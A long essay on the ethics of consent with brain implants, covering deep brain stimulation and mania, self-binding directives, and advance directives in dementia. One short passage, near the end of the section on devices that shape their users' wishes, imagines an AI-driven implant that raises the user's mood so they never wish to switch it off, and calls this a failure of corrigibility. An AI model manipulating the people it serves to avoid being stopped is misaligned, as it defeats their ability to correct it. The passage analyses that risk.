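Philosophers have discussed the case in terms of authenticity, which roughly means whether a person's wishes and feelings are really their own. Kraemer had already applied this idea to Parkinson's patients with stimulators in *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (2011). In a later article on the Dutch case, she suggested that the man might have chosen stimulation because he felt authentic with it and alienated from his life without it. If so, respecting his competence and his authenticity could require different things.

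Richter calls this speculative, because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation and not on anything the patient said about himself. That seems fair, since the patient may simply have wanted to walk. *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014), a reply to Kraemer, rejects the idea that autonomy and authenticity are separate principles and argues that a person needs both competence and authenticity to be autonomous. This may well be a better definition, but it does not settle what a doctor should do for someone who can be competent or authentic but not both at once.

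Beeker and colleagues doubt that authenticity can work as a test of competence. Doctors could apply it only after the patient had decided, and they would be tempted to call a choice inauthentic because they disliked it. Serious illness also changes people's goals for understandable reasons, so a change of mind is weak evidence that a choice is inauthentic.

Beeker and colleagues prefer a theory from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which people act autonomously when they act on desires that they want to have. His standard example of someone who fails this test is an addict who takes the drug while wishing not to want it. A manic man who spends his savings on an impulse he would disown is in a similar position. But Beeker and colleagues acknowledge that case reports rarely reveal which desires patients want to have. A deeper problem is that stimulation might also alter those higher-level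 wishes, so a patient who came to approve of his own recklessness would pass Frankfurt's test.

Leentjens and colleagues are less worried about changes in identity. Divorce and bereavement also force people to revise their idea of who they are, and people don't generally consider that wrong in itself. They think it matters more whether patients experience the change as disruptive or liberating. This criterion works well for someone who feels freed from an obsession, but it is a poor guide in mania, which can feel liberating even as the patient runs up debts.

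### Asking the same question with the device on and off

Meier and D'Sa look for a procedure that doctors can use without first settling what a true self is. They distinguish two effects of stimulation. A "threshold effect" changes whether a patient has capacity, as happened to the Dutch man. With a "supra-threshold effect", the patient has capacity throughout, but stimulation changes what they choose.

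Their procedure applies whenever a patient with a stimulator needs to consent to another treatment. If the patient lacks capacity, the clinician first tries the opposite setting. Once the patient has capacity, the clinician records the decision and offers to ask again with the device in the other setting. If both answers agree, the treatment can go ahead.

Meier and D'Sa stress that a clinician can offer to change the settings but cannot insist that a competent patient accept, and that a patient who declines keeps the right to decide about treatment. They also want doctors to warn patients before the original surgery that stimulation may influence their later decisions, and to repeat the warning whenever such a decision comes up.

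Meier and D'Sa propose five ways to choose between the two answers when they differ, or to get around the disagreement. The fictional Ruth, introduced earlier as an example of what a capacity test can miss, shows how much depends on which of the five a clinician uses.

Ruth has Parkinson's disease and a stimulator that helps her move but lowers her mood. She also has bowel cancer, and surgeons offer her two operations. The simpler one would improve her quality of life but leave the cancer in place and give her a stoma, an opening in the abdomen for waste. In the harder one, they would try to remove the cancer and any affected lymph nodes and perhaps rejoin the bowel. At her first consultation, with the device on, she turns down the harder operation because of its risks and long recovery, but she leans towards it at the second, with the device off.

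One option is to follow the preference Ruth has when her device is in its usual state. She normally has her stimulator on, so she would get the simpler operation. This respects the preference she holds most of the time, and she will probably be in the same state afterwards, when she has to live with the result. But if her neurologist reduced the stimulation a year later and her mood lifted, she might wish she had tried to have the cancer removed, and by then it could be too late.

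If the surgeons followed Ruth's latest decision, she would get the harder operation, because her second consultation took place with the device off. Clinics often work this way, and it gives patients the most time to gather information and think. But the result depends on the order of the appointments. If the surgeons had seen her first with the device off and then with it on, the same rule would have given her a stoma. The decision may also be unstable, since Ruth could turn the stimulator back on, become pessimistic again and withdraw her consent on the morning of surgery.

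**Following the earliest decision** would again lead to the simpler operation. Almost its only advantage is that it often gives the same result as following the decision made in the patient's usual state, because patients tend to arrive at a first consultation with the device set as normal. But Ruth would have had the least time to reflect on that decision. This approach would also need a new law, because patients with capacity can currently change their minds.

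One method is to show the patient her own earlier reasons. The clinician asks Ruth to explain her choice with the device on and writes down her exact words. The clinician then switches the device off, waits, and asks her to decide again and give her reasons before showing her what she said earlier. Ruth might recognise that her objection to the long recovery came mostly from low mood, or she might still find it persuasive. Meier and D'Sa expect this method to give the most detailed picture of what a patient wants.

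It is also the slowest, and more time would not fix its other flaw, which is that Ruth would be judging with the device off the reasons she gave with it on. To treat both states equally, the clinician would have to switch it on again and let her judge the reasons she gave with it off. Her two judgments might still conflict, and she has no third state in which to settle the disagreement. She also cannot easily tell which of her thoughts the stimulation has influenced, because people tend to fit its effects into a story that makes sense to them.

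Someone else could try to decide which answer fits Ruth's life better, but a surgeon rarely knows a patient well enough. A relative might know her well enough, but involving one would need Ruth's consent and would bring the relative's own wishes into the decision. *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value* (2017) warns that patients can feel alienated when others try to impose values on them.

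If Ruth's main fear is the recovery, the surgeons could change what they offer her by planning more support or looking for a less demanding version of the operation. If she then chose the same treatment with the device on and off, nobody would need to decide which of her answers to accept. But a less demanding version may not exist. A team that kept removing options until her answers matched could also leave her with only one plan, which would satisfy the procedure but defeat its purpose.

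Meier and D'Sa do not say which method is best, because they think that would require taking sides on what authenticity is and what makes someone the same person over time. The choice can still depend on the stakes. Following the usual state seems reasonable for decisions that a patient can reverse next month. Ruth's decision may be irreversible, so extra appointments are justified to show her both sets of reasons and to see whether the surgeons can offer something better. It would also make sense to look for a stimulator setting that helps her move without lowering her mood.

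### Where asking twice does not work

Much of the procedure depends on how quickly the effects of stimulation wear off. Meier and D'Sa put the transition at up to a few hours in some patients, and it varies with electrode position. An answer given too soon after the switch may reflect a mixture of both states. Inserting electrodes also permanently scars brain tissue, and years of stimulation may cause other permanent changes, so turning the stimulator off may not return the person to how they were before surgery. Ruth would also remember the first consultation during the second.

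The procedure suits patients with movement disorders better than those who have a stimulator for a psychiatric condition. Ruth's low mood is a side effect, but a stimulator for severe depression is meant to treat mood, so switching it off to check a decision could bring back extreme distress or put the patient in danger. The patient's two answers would also be hard to compare, because the illness would have returned by the time of the second.

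The Dutch case shows another limit of Meier and D'Sa's method. The man lacked capacity with stimulation on, so his only valid answer was the one he gave with it off, and his doctors had nothing to compare it with. The method can identify the state in which such a patient is able to decide, but it cannot show that this state is neutral. In this case it plainly was not, because the man's symptoms confined him to bed when stimulation was off.

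### How often stimulation changes people

Asking twice takes time, and most patients may not need it. Beeker and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4% of patients develop hypomania, a milder form of mania, after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. The cases they retell include a 72-year-old who bought a car although he had been too disabled to drive for years. Another man began gambling within a month of treatment. His debts led to the sale of his house, and he attempted suicide three times.

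The stimulator may not have caused the gambling. Parkinson's disease and the drugs that treat it can also weaken impulse control, and the gambler recovered after his doctors stopped one of his drugs and left the stimulation on. In some other patients, gambling problems improved with stimulation. Two of the three authors who make these points have received money from stimulator manufacturers, but the gambler's recovery is good evidence no matter who reports it. Horstkötter and de Wert add that manic side effects have become much rarer as surgeons have learned more about where to place the electrodes.

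Deli and Green (2024), in *Deep Brain Stimulation for Consciousness Disorders; Technical and Ethical Considerations*, cite a critical review that found ethicists write about personality changes more than their frequency warrants. The literature is heavy on opinion. Of the 77 texts in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were reviews, commentaries and the like, and only two were original articles with quantitative data.

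*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, one of the more reassuring studies, followed 49 people with Parkinson's disease, who named the traits they most feared losing. After surgery, both the patients and their care partners rated those traits as stronger than before. But at a rate of 4%, about two of the 49 would have hypomania, and average ratings could easily obscure their changes. A manic patient may also rate his own generosity or confidence very highly, although that would not explain the partners' ratings.

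*Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, a review of interview research, reports that some patients described behaviour "bordering on mania" and that one looked back on compulsive shopping as "ridiculous". *Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?* reasonably argues that many patients show no noticeable change, but enough do that doctors should take the question seriously. Researchers also lack an agreed definition of personality, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of the psychological evidence, so two researchers can study the same patients and count different numbers of personality changes.

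The Dutch man's case is therefore a poor guide to what a typical patient should expect. Ruth's problem could be more common, because it takes only a shift in mood or in willingness to accept risk, not a change of personality. None of these figures show how often patients would choose a different treatment with the device in its other state, which we would need to know to judge whether Meier and D'Sa's second consultation is worth offering to everyone.

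### When the stimulation never settles

Their method also assumes that the device has a state to return to, but adaptive DBS does not stay at one level. In January 2025, doctors at Amsterdam UMC became the first in the world to use it on a patient outside a study, according to SmartHealth's *Elektroden geven prikkel als brein er zelf om vraagt* (2025). The electrodes deliver a pulse in response to a pattern of brain activity that engineers have linked to symptoms. The Dutch headline describes this as the brain itself asking for a pulse, but the patient has not asked for anything.

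A clinician can still switch an adaptive stimulator off and compare the patient's answers, but the strength of stimulation now varies while the device is on. If Ruth had such a device, she might discuss her operation at ten o'clock under strong stimulation and again at eleven under weak stimulation. If her answers differed, the cause might be the device or just an hour's thought. Following the answer she gives in her usual state would no longer give a clear result either, because she would have no single usual state.

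The clinician could hold the output steady during the consultation, which would make the conditions repeatable but put Ruth in a state she rarely experiences. It might be better to let the device run normally, ask her on several days and record the output each time. If she gave the same answer throughout, the variation would not matter. If her answers changed with the output, she and her doctors would at least know that the stimulation was playing a part. A learning controller would make even this method harder to use, because the same brain signal could produce a different output a month later.

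Thinking about a decision could also change the stimulation. Suppose a device for depression responds to signs of low mood. A frightening conversation about surgery might produce those signs, the device would increase its output, and the surgery would seem less frightening, though nobody had decided that it should. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* gives a similar example, in which a woman at a close friend's funeral finds that she is not really sad, because her stimulator has responded to her grief as it would to worsening depression.

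Deli and Green think adaptive stimulation increases autonomy, because the patient's own physiology directs it and it can respond to events outside the hospital. They are probably right about tremors, since hardly anyone wants one. The argument is weaker for mood, because grief and depression can look alike in a brain signal, and most people would want a device to treat only depression. Richter considers having the device ask the user before it stimulates, but notes that doing so several times a day would be impractical.

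### A device that shapes the wishes it should follow

All these difficulties arise because an implant's settings should depend on what the user wants, but those settings may also affect what the user wants.

When the decision is about the device itself, the user's choice may depend on its current setting. If the user would choose the same setting whether the device is on or off, their wish is clear. If they prefer "on" when it is on and "off" when it is off, they will approve of whichever setting they are living with, so whoever first switched the device on has in effect made the decision. If they always want the opposite of what they have, a device that obeyed them would switch back and forth forever. The Dutch man chose "on" while his stimulator was off, and his choice while it was on had no authority because he lacked capacity in that state.

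One option is to follow what the person wanted before surgery. They formed that preference without the stimulator's influence, but under the disease's, and before they had experienced stimulation. Richter thinks that such instructions could help if a patient fell into an untreatable manic state. But if only the patient's personality had changed, Richter would not remove the device against their present wishes, even if they had asked for this beforehand. That seems right for someone who still has capacity, and it means that wishes from before the operation do not automatically override later ones.

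Since no setting is neutral, it matters a great deal who controls the settings. Clinicians set the Dutch man's stimulator to treat his movement, not to win his approval. The mania was a side effect, and they could switch the stimulator off to ask him what he wanted. If the makers of a more capable system trained it to maximise the user's reported satisfaction, it could learn that elevating the user's mood worked better than relieving their symptoms. The user would then approve of the device and have no wish to turn it off.

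Such an implant could obey every stop command and still not be corrigible, because it would be steering the person entitled to give the command. Checking for this would mean asking the user while the system was not influencing them, on a schedule it did not control. The Dutch doctors did something similar when they arranged to switch off the stimulation periodically and ask their patient again.

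## Refusing a change to an implant during mania

The Dutch man with Parkinson's disease was clear-headed when he chose to live with the mania his stimulator caused. Most people who become manic with an implant haven't made that choice, and their episode will probably pass within weeks or months. Until it does, their doctors may have to decide what to do about a device the patient won't let them change.

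### Mr Johnson's stimulator

A teaching case for psychiatrists describes a fictional patient, Steven Johnson, a 49-year-old advertising executive with severe depression. Many drugs, electroconvulsive therapy and psychotherapy have given him little lasting relief, so he receives a vagus nerve stimulator, a device under the skin of the chest that sends regular pulses to a nerve in the neck. He keeps taking the antidepressant sertraline, and his mood improves moderately over six months.

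In the eighth month he starts sleeping three or four hours a night without feeling tired. He argues with his wife, tells her he is leaving his firm to become a property developer, and paces the halls talking loudly. She takes him to hospital, where doctors diagnose mania. He says he will take other medicines but will not let them adjust the stimulator.

His psychiatrist could switch the device off despite his refusal, refuse to treat the mania unless he agrees to have the device off, or treat the mania with medicine and leave the device alone. The model answer is the third option, because it respects his wishes and is likely to help him. In the story he takes lithium, the mania clears in three weeks and he goes home.

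Refusing him medicine unless he gives up the stimulator is plainly the worst of these, since it uses his need for treatment as leverage. The choice between the other two ought to depend on whether switching off helps, but there is very little evidence on that. The answer cites reports on four real patients who became manic six to nine months after getting the device. Two recovered on medicine with the stimulator still running. Doctors switched it off in the other two, and turned one back on a month after the mania had ended, without setting off another episode. Nobody can tell from four patients whether switching off made any difference, and the largest registries of people with these stimulators do not record how often mania occurs. Mr Johnson's sertraline may also have contributed, because antidepressants can trigger mania, but the case does not mention stopping it.

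### Whether he could decide

The case does not establish whether Mr Johnson had the capacity to refuse. Little sleep and a rash business plan do not show that he lacked it, although severe mania often brings psychosis and changes in thinking that can remove capacity. His refusal was binding if he understood that the stimulator might be contributing to his mania and still wanted it left alone. If he could not weigh that possibility, his doctors still had to take his objection seriously but were not bound by it.

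The same doubt applies to his agreement to take lithium, though it is easier to overlook because doctors are more likely to question a patient's capacity when he refuses than when he agrees. A man who cannot weigh a decision about his stimulator may also be unable to weigh one about a drug that needs regular blood tests and can harm the kidneys. If he lacked capacity for both decisions, his doctors needed a surrogate, perhaps his wife, to decide about both. He could also have had capacity for only one, for example if he understood the drug well enough but believed that the stimulator gave him new powers.

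Leaving the device alone was probably right in any of these situations, but mainly because Mr Johnson accepted a medicine that worked. That answer is much less helpful for a patient who refuses both the medicine and the change to the device, or who is still manic after a month on lithium.

### A treatment that carries on by itself

The case also raises the wider question of whether a ward psychiatrist has a duty to stop a stimulator that they did not prescribe, do not administer, and may never have handled before. A stimulator, like a defibrillator, keeps working until someone decides to stop it, so doctors cannot withhold it like the next dose of a drug while they look for a surrogate. The case does not provide a general answer.

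Mr Johnson's consent to the surgery offers only limited guidance. He agreed to stimulation for depression, and his psychiatrist went through the risks with him, but nothing suggests that anyone asked what he would want if he became manic. A reasonable interim rule would be to keep the last setting he accepted while he had capacity, unless there is good reason to think it is harming him. In that case, the rule would be to make whichever change is easiest to undo. For a vagus nerve stimulator, this might mean pausing it. Its benefits build up over many months, so a few weeks without it may do little harm. Pausing deep brain stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder could be more dangerous.

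Doctors can often avoid the harder choices by waiting, because a manic patient is likely to regain capacity. Mr Johnson could have decided about his own stimulator three weeks later. But waiting only works if the patient is reasonably safe in the meantime, and people in a manic episode can ruin their lives in less than three weeks.

### How a self-binding directive works

A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, asks others to override the person's own later refusal in stated circumstances. In Homer, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore him when he begged for release. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, these directives differ from ordinary psychiatric advance directives in two main ways. The patient writes the directive with the treatment team, whose representative also signs it,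 and cannot revoke it during the kind of crisis it was written for.

The Netherlands has the most detailed procedure, and *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) describes its main steps. Someone must first confirm that the person has capacity when writing the directive. The directive must state the conditions that put it into effect, the care requested, how long compulsory treatment may last, how long the directive stays valid, and whom to contact. In a crisis, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case, and a judge must authorise the treatment before staff may give it over the patient's objections. Changing or cancelling the directive has the same requirements as making it, including the capacity check, so a patient cannot cancel it while too manic to decide.

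After recovering, Mr Johnson might write something like this for his stimulator:

> If I sleep less than four hours a night for three nights and do not feel tired, my wife or my psychiatrist may ask for an urgent assessment. A psychiatrist from outside my treatment team must carry it out. If that psychiatrist finds that I cannot weigh a decision about my stimulator, my team may turn it down or off, even if I object. They may not turn it up or operate on me. They must tell me whenever they change it. The outside psychiatrist must see me every week. This permission ends when I regain capacity or after 28 days, whichever comes first. My team must then ask me which setting I want. I can cancel this document whenever I have capacity. It expires after a year.

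The trigger is lack of sleep because his wife can observe it and it was one of the first things to change. It leads only to an assessment, since people also lose sleep over a new baby or a sick parent. The directive lets the team turn the stimulator down but not up, so they cannot use it to calm him in a way he never agreed to.

Someone with a stimulator for severe depression might make the opposite request, asking the team to keep it running even if a relapse led the patient to demand that it be switched off. This is harder to justify than turning a device down against a patient's objection, because the team would be continuing to stimulate the brain of someone who is asking them to stop, rather than taking a treatment away. The person might have excellent reasons for the request, particularly if earlier relapses had made them suicidal, but honoring it would call for a stricter check on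 capacity and a shorter time limit.

### Why people want to bind themselves

Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, argue that these directives can be the most rational way to deal with an imperfect situation. People with bipolar disorder may know from experience that mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage and that they will refuse help during it. Letting people they trust enforce treatment can then seem better than living with the consequences, even though the enforcement itself may be traumatic.

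This argument depends on the person knowing the pattern of the illness. Mr Johnson had never been manic, and neither had anyone in his family, so he could have drafted his directive from experience only after the first episode. But psychiatrists already knew that mania could, in rare cases, follow stimulation, so they could have asked him before the operation what he would want. An answer based on a description of mania deserves less weight than one based on memories of it, but it would still be enough to support a brief, reversible change to the settings. His doctors would also have known more about his wishes when he arrived at the hospital.

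In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a 2017 survey in which the charity Bipolar UK asked its mailing list whether people's advance care plans should be respected even if they no longer agreed with them during an episode of illness. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought this a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it.

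The researchers also analysed written explanations from 565 of them, 82% of whom were in favour. Among these supporters, 89% wrote that illness distorted their thinking or decisions, and 13% mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. One already had such an arrangement with mental health staff and wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

These figures probably overstate support among people with bipolar disorder in general. Only 5.6% of those on the mailing list completed the survey, counting carers as well as patients, and the question began with the statement that some people thought the idea was a good one. Most of those who gave reasons were white British, and they were unusually well educated. But a third had experienced compulsion themselves, having been detained under mental health law, and the proportion was higher among supporters (36%) than among opponents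 (25%). The survey did not cover implants, and someone who accepts forced medication might feel differently about forced changes to a device inside their body.

People who have used these directives also tend to speak well of them. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven Dutch patients who had a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Some said the directive had improved trust between patients and staff. The policy expert thought that just having the document gave some people enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. But the researchers found the patients through the professionals treating them, so people who felt trapped by a directive may never have heard about the interviews.

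### Abuse, changed minds and coercion

Ethicists are more divided. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles, of which 38 gave promoting patients' autonomy as a reason for using the directives and 26 raised the concern that they would diminish it. Many articles included both arguments. The counts show how common each argument is, not whether it is right, and only seven of the articles included empirical evidence.

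John Stuart Mill argued that people cannot validly sell themselves into slavery, because doing so gives up the freedom that makes a contract binding. This objection would apply to a directive that could never be cancelled. Mr Johnson's lasts for 28 days at most, and he can cancel it once he recovers. He gives up far less than a slave does, and the directive is meant to restore his ability to decide for himself.

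Abuse is a more serious worry. Thirteen of the articles that Stephenson and colleagues reviewed warn that others might use these directives to put undue pressure on patients to accept treatment or admission. One respondent to the Bipolar UK survey found mania enjoyable and productive, did most harm when depressed, and expected that a psychiatrist would still press them to agree to treatment for both. A directive limited to depression would suit this person, if they could get a psychiatrist to accept it. Patients therefore need someone independent to help them draft a directive. If it covers an implant, that helper should not work for the team that put the implant in, because the team may be reluctant to see it switched off.

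People can also change their minds and forget to update the document. An expiry date mostly solves this, though a year is long enough for a marriage to end and for a trusted spouse to become the last person the patient wants in charge. Fifteen of the articles raise a deeper objection, that there is no obvious reason for past wishes to outrank present ones. One survey respondent wrote that even when mad they were still human and had a right to make bad decisions.

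A directive that takes effect only after someone loses capacity can answer much of this, because they can still change their mind while they have capacity. Stephenson and colleagues recommend testing directives of this kind. But patients want early intervention, and in early mania they may still have capacity. One of the Dutch patients never became dangerous, and valued the directive because doctors would otherwise have had to wait until that happened. A directive tied to capacity can help if someone loses capacity before becoming dangerous, but if they lose it only at the very end, the directive will take effect too late to do much good.

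Most supporters in the Bipolar UK survey described a definite shift into distorted thinking, which suggests that this gap exists for many of them. Gergel and colleagues treat the finding as evidence against the common fear that doctors would intervene too soon. It is some evidence, but the respondents described the shift from memory, and the start of an episode may seem more distinct in hindsight than it did to anyone at the time. Eighteen of the articles in the review mention that capacity is difficult to assess, either when the person writes the directive or when someone wants to use it.

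Coercion also works differently with an implant. To force medication on someone, staff may have to hold them down, which is frightening and can injure people but also makes staff think hard first. If clinicians could turn down a stimulator remotely, they could override a refusal without entering the room, and the patient might not notice. This would be much less violent but much easier to overuse, so Mr Johnson's directive requires the team to tell him about every change.

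### The law in the Netherlands and England

Dutch law has allowed self-binding directives since 2008, and since 2020 has done so under a compulsory care act. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) explains that a judge may authorise compulsory care only if the patient's mental disorder creates a risk of harm and the care is proportionate and a last resort. Staff must respect a competent patient's wishes unless the patient's life is in danger or others are at serious risk. Compulsory care under the act can include medical procedures as well as drugs, so it probably covers reprogramming a stimulator.

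Very few people in the Netherlands complete a directive, and doctors rarely provide compulsory care based on one. The delays are one likely reason. A comparison of three European countries, also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that obtaining authorisation can take over four weeks, longer than the three weeks it took Mr Johnson's mania to clear up.

The Dutch government has proposed draft amendments that would reduce this delay. Once the public prosecutor had applied to the judge, the clinician in charge could begin the care described in the directive and continue it until the judge ruled. But the draft would also require the case to meet the ordinary criteria for compulsory care, including serious harm resulting from the disorder. If judges read this requirement strictly, care could begin later than patients with directives want.

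Gloeckler and colleagues note that in Germany, by contrast, a valid refusal of treatment in an advance directive binds doctors even when the patient is in hospital involuntarily. If Mr Johnson were in Germany and had written, while he had capacity, that nobody was to adjust his stimulator during mania, he would therefore have a strong claim to have it left alone.

England has no law that makes self-binding directives enforceable. The Mental Health Act 2025 gives a statutory role to advance choice documents, in which people with capacity record what they would want if they became seriously unwell. Clinicians must take these wishes into account, but the document does not bind the patient to accept treatment. The government planned to phase the act in over several years. Meanwhile, if Mr Johnson lacked capacity and his doctors were deciding under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, his written statement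 would be strong evidence of what he wanted, though they could depart from it.

Pugh, Aziz and colleagues (2018) found in *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act* that under English law at the time, doctors could in principle give deep brain stimulation for a mental disorder without the patient's consent, and for the first three months without independent approval. They proposed requiring patients to pass the full capacity test, including the ability to weigh information, because stimulation might change how much weight a patient gave to different considerations. They would make exceptions only to save life or prevent serious deterioration. Their proposal was mainly about starting stimulation, but the same concern applies when a patient refuses to have it reduced.

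### When the device carries out the instruction

Some implants already act on an instruction the user gave in a calmer state, without involving a doctor or judge. A team led by the neurosurgeon Casey Halpern at the University of Pennsylvania has tested one in people with loss-of-control eating, who feel unable to stop eating once they start. The researchers designed a trial for six people and in 2022 published results from the first two, who both had binge eating disorder and severe obesity.

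Surgeons placed electrodes in two patients' nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward and craving. For about six months the device only recorded, and the researchers identified a rise in low-frequency activity that accompanied cravings before a binge. They programmed the device to stimulate whenever it detected this signal. Over the next six months both patients reported better control over their eating, and each lost at least about five kilograms. With only two patients and no comparison group, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the stimulation from the effects of expectation or the close attention the patients received.

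Like someone who writes a self-binding directive, these patients decided in advance what should happen at a moment when they expected to want something else. But the device acts within seconds of detecting the signal, and is meant to weaken the craving before the person gives in to it rather than override a refusal. This is gentler, but it gives the user little chance to object at the time, or even to notice that there is something to object to.

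It also skips the assessment of capacity. Craving food does not mean that someone lacks capacity, and the device cannot distinguish a binge from a birthday dinner the person was looking forward to. Skipping the assessment is tolerable for a brief pulse that the user agreed to and can ask the researchers to discontinue, but it would not be for mania, where the instruction is to disregard the user's requests.

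The signal may also change. In 2025 the Pennsylvania team reported on another participant, who was taking tirzepatide, a drug for diabetes and obesity. At first the craving signal was quiet and the participant thought little about food, but after about five months both the signal and the preoccupation with food had returned. A directive that relies on such a signal therefore needs regular checks that the signal still means what it did when the user agreed to the directive.

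A more capable implant might detect Mr Johnson's mania from his sleep, speech and brain activity before his wife did. It could usefully alert his wife or his psychiatrist. If it also judged whether he had capacity, it would be deciding whether to obey his instructions about itself. Under the Dutch procedure, judging capacity involves an independent psychiatrist and a judge, and earlier detection would give them more time.

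## Instructions made before dementia

Mr Johnson's mania cleared in three weeks, and he could then have told his doctors whether they had done what he wanted, but someone with advanced dementia will not recover to do that. If she wrote instructions while she had capacity, they are probably her last considered decision about her treatment. But she may live for years afterwards with different wishes, sometimes happily. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether the old instructions should still be followed.

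### Margo

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin retold a medical student's account of Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. She read mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump at random, and she painted nearly the same picture again and again. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

Dworkin then imagined that years earlier, while she still had full capacity, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He thought that if she now caught pneumonia, her doctors should withhold antibiotics, both for her own good and out of respect for her right to decide.

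The first argument separates two kinds of interests. People have experiential interests in things they do because they enjoy them. Bae gives the example of golf in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*. Someone who doesn't enjoy golf is not making a mistake, and their life is no worse for it. People have critical interests in things that make their life as a whole better or worse, such as being close to their children, and they can be wrong to neglect these. Margo's painting served an experiential interest, but her wish not to spend the end of her life with dementia expressed a critical one, and Dworkin held that it survived her forgetting it. On his view, letting her die would be in her best interests even though she was enjoying herself.

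The second argument is for precedent autonomy, the claim that a person's earlier competent decisions should govern their later treatment. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argued that we should respect even choices that seem unwise because autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. Someone with serious dementia has lost that general ability, so her present choices do not have the authority to cancel a decision she made when she had it. Dworkin rejected the alternative explanation, that people usually know their own interests best, because we let people smoke even when they themselves think they shouldn't. That explanation would give little support to directives about dementia, since people are poor judges of conditions they have never experienced.

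Dworkin imagined a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions that is meant to hold even if he later begs for one. Dworkin would give him blood if he lost his nerve and pleaded for it while competent, even if everyone knew he would be appalled the next day, but would withhold it if he pleaded only because an accident had deranged him. Since the man would regret the transfusion in both cases, Dworkin concluded that regret could not explain the difference and that the deranged plea lacks authority.

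This shows that expected regret alone does not justify ignoring a plea. Regret may still matter in the deranged man's case, because he is both incompetent and certain to be appalled when he recovers. Margo will never recover. A closer comparison would be a Witness who was permanently deranged and would live contentedly for another twenty years after the transfusion. Many people who would withhold blood from Dworkin's man would hesitate to withhold it from this Witness.

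*Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* goes further, arguing that respect for autonomy covers only desires the person still has. This is probably too strong, because we carry out the wills of dead people, who no longer want anything, at least partly out of respect for their decisions. Margo's document deserves some weight, but Dworkin has not shown that it should outweigh everything about her present life.

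### What Dresser objects to

The American legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), replied that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. One of her reasons is that people often write directives without knowing much about dementia, and they cannot know how it will feel to them. Lonergan, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Advance Care Planning for People with Parkinson's*, similarly note that treatment preferences in general shift with experience and are hard to predict.

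A writer's ignorance of what dementia is like is a good reason to doubt their instructions, but the strength of that reason depends on how much they know. Somebody who ticks a box on a standard form knows much less than somebody who nursed a parent through the disease. Even the person who nursed a parent has seen dementia only from the outside, where the losses are easier to see than whatever pleasure remains.

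Dresser's concern for the present patient is harder to answer. Margo is the one who will get the antibiotics or die without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that a surrogate decides how a life should go from now on and cannot change the past. Dworkin could reply that the decision affects how Margo's whole life turns out, including the part in which she hoped to avoid this. But that reply has little force for people who don't think of their life as a story that a bad ending would spoil.

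Doubts about personal identity also count against the directive. On some theories, a person continues to exist only if enough of their memory and character remains. If Margo has lost too much of both, the woman who signed the document was somebody else and had no right to refuse antibiotics on Margo's behalf. Dworkin believed identity survives even the most severe dementia, and he conceded that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it did not.

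If Margo were a new person, as this objection claims, she would also have no savings or marriage, and her daughter would be visiting a stranger. Hardly anyone treats people with dementia that way, and families would be right to resist it. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* offers a milder version in which a weak psychological connection weakens the directive without cancelling it. That avoids the absurd results, but it makes directives weakest in severe dementia, the condition many people write them for.

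### What someone with dementia may still value

Dworkin's argument depends on Margo having lost the capacity for autonomy altogether. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputed that in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two abilities that Dworkin had combined: holding values, and working out how to act on them. Alzheimer's can damage the second long before the first. A woman who once valued independence above everything may no longer care about it but still care deeply about her family, even if her memory is too poor for her to arrange to see them. Jaworska argues that the woman's present values should guide her treatment, and that her surrogate should help her act on them.

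Hawkins notes in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* that a patient may keep the capacity to value without forming any new values. Such a patient could still say something important about a treatment if someone explained what it would let her keep doing.

Jaworska's view improves on Dworkin's for people in the middle stages of dementia. It also fits the law better, because the law usually tests capacity for one decision at a time, while Dworkin makes a single judgement about the whole person. But valuing one's family doesn't always settle a medical question, because a woman might love her children and still be content to die. It's also unclear how much the view helps Margo, who may enjoy painting without valuing it in Jaworska's sense. And Jaworska, like Dworkin, sets a threshold below which present interests lose their authority, even though someone who can no longer value anything can still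 be frightened or in pain.

*Advance decisions in dementia* argues that even these patients should have some right to autonomy in the present, because having a choice respected gives them a sense of liberty. That seems right for small matters, but for a decision about life and death, the more important question is what the patient will go through if others follow the directive and if they don't.

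### The Dutch euthanasia case

In April 2016, a geriatrician at a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) describes the case in detail. Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless a doctor performs it and meets six conditions, which include a voluntary, well-considered request and unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. If the patient can no longer express her will, a written directive can replace the request.

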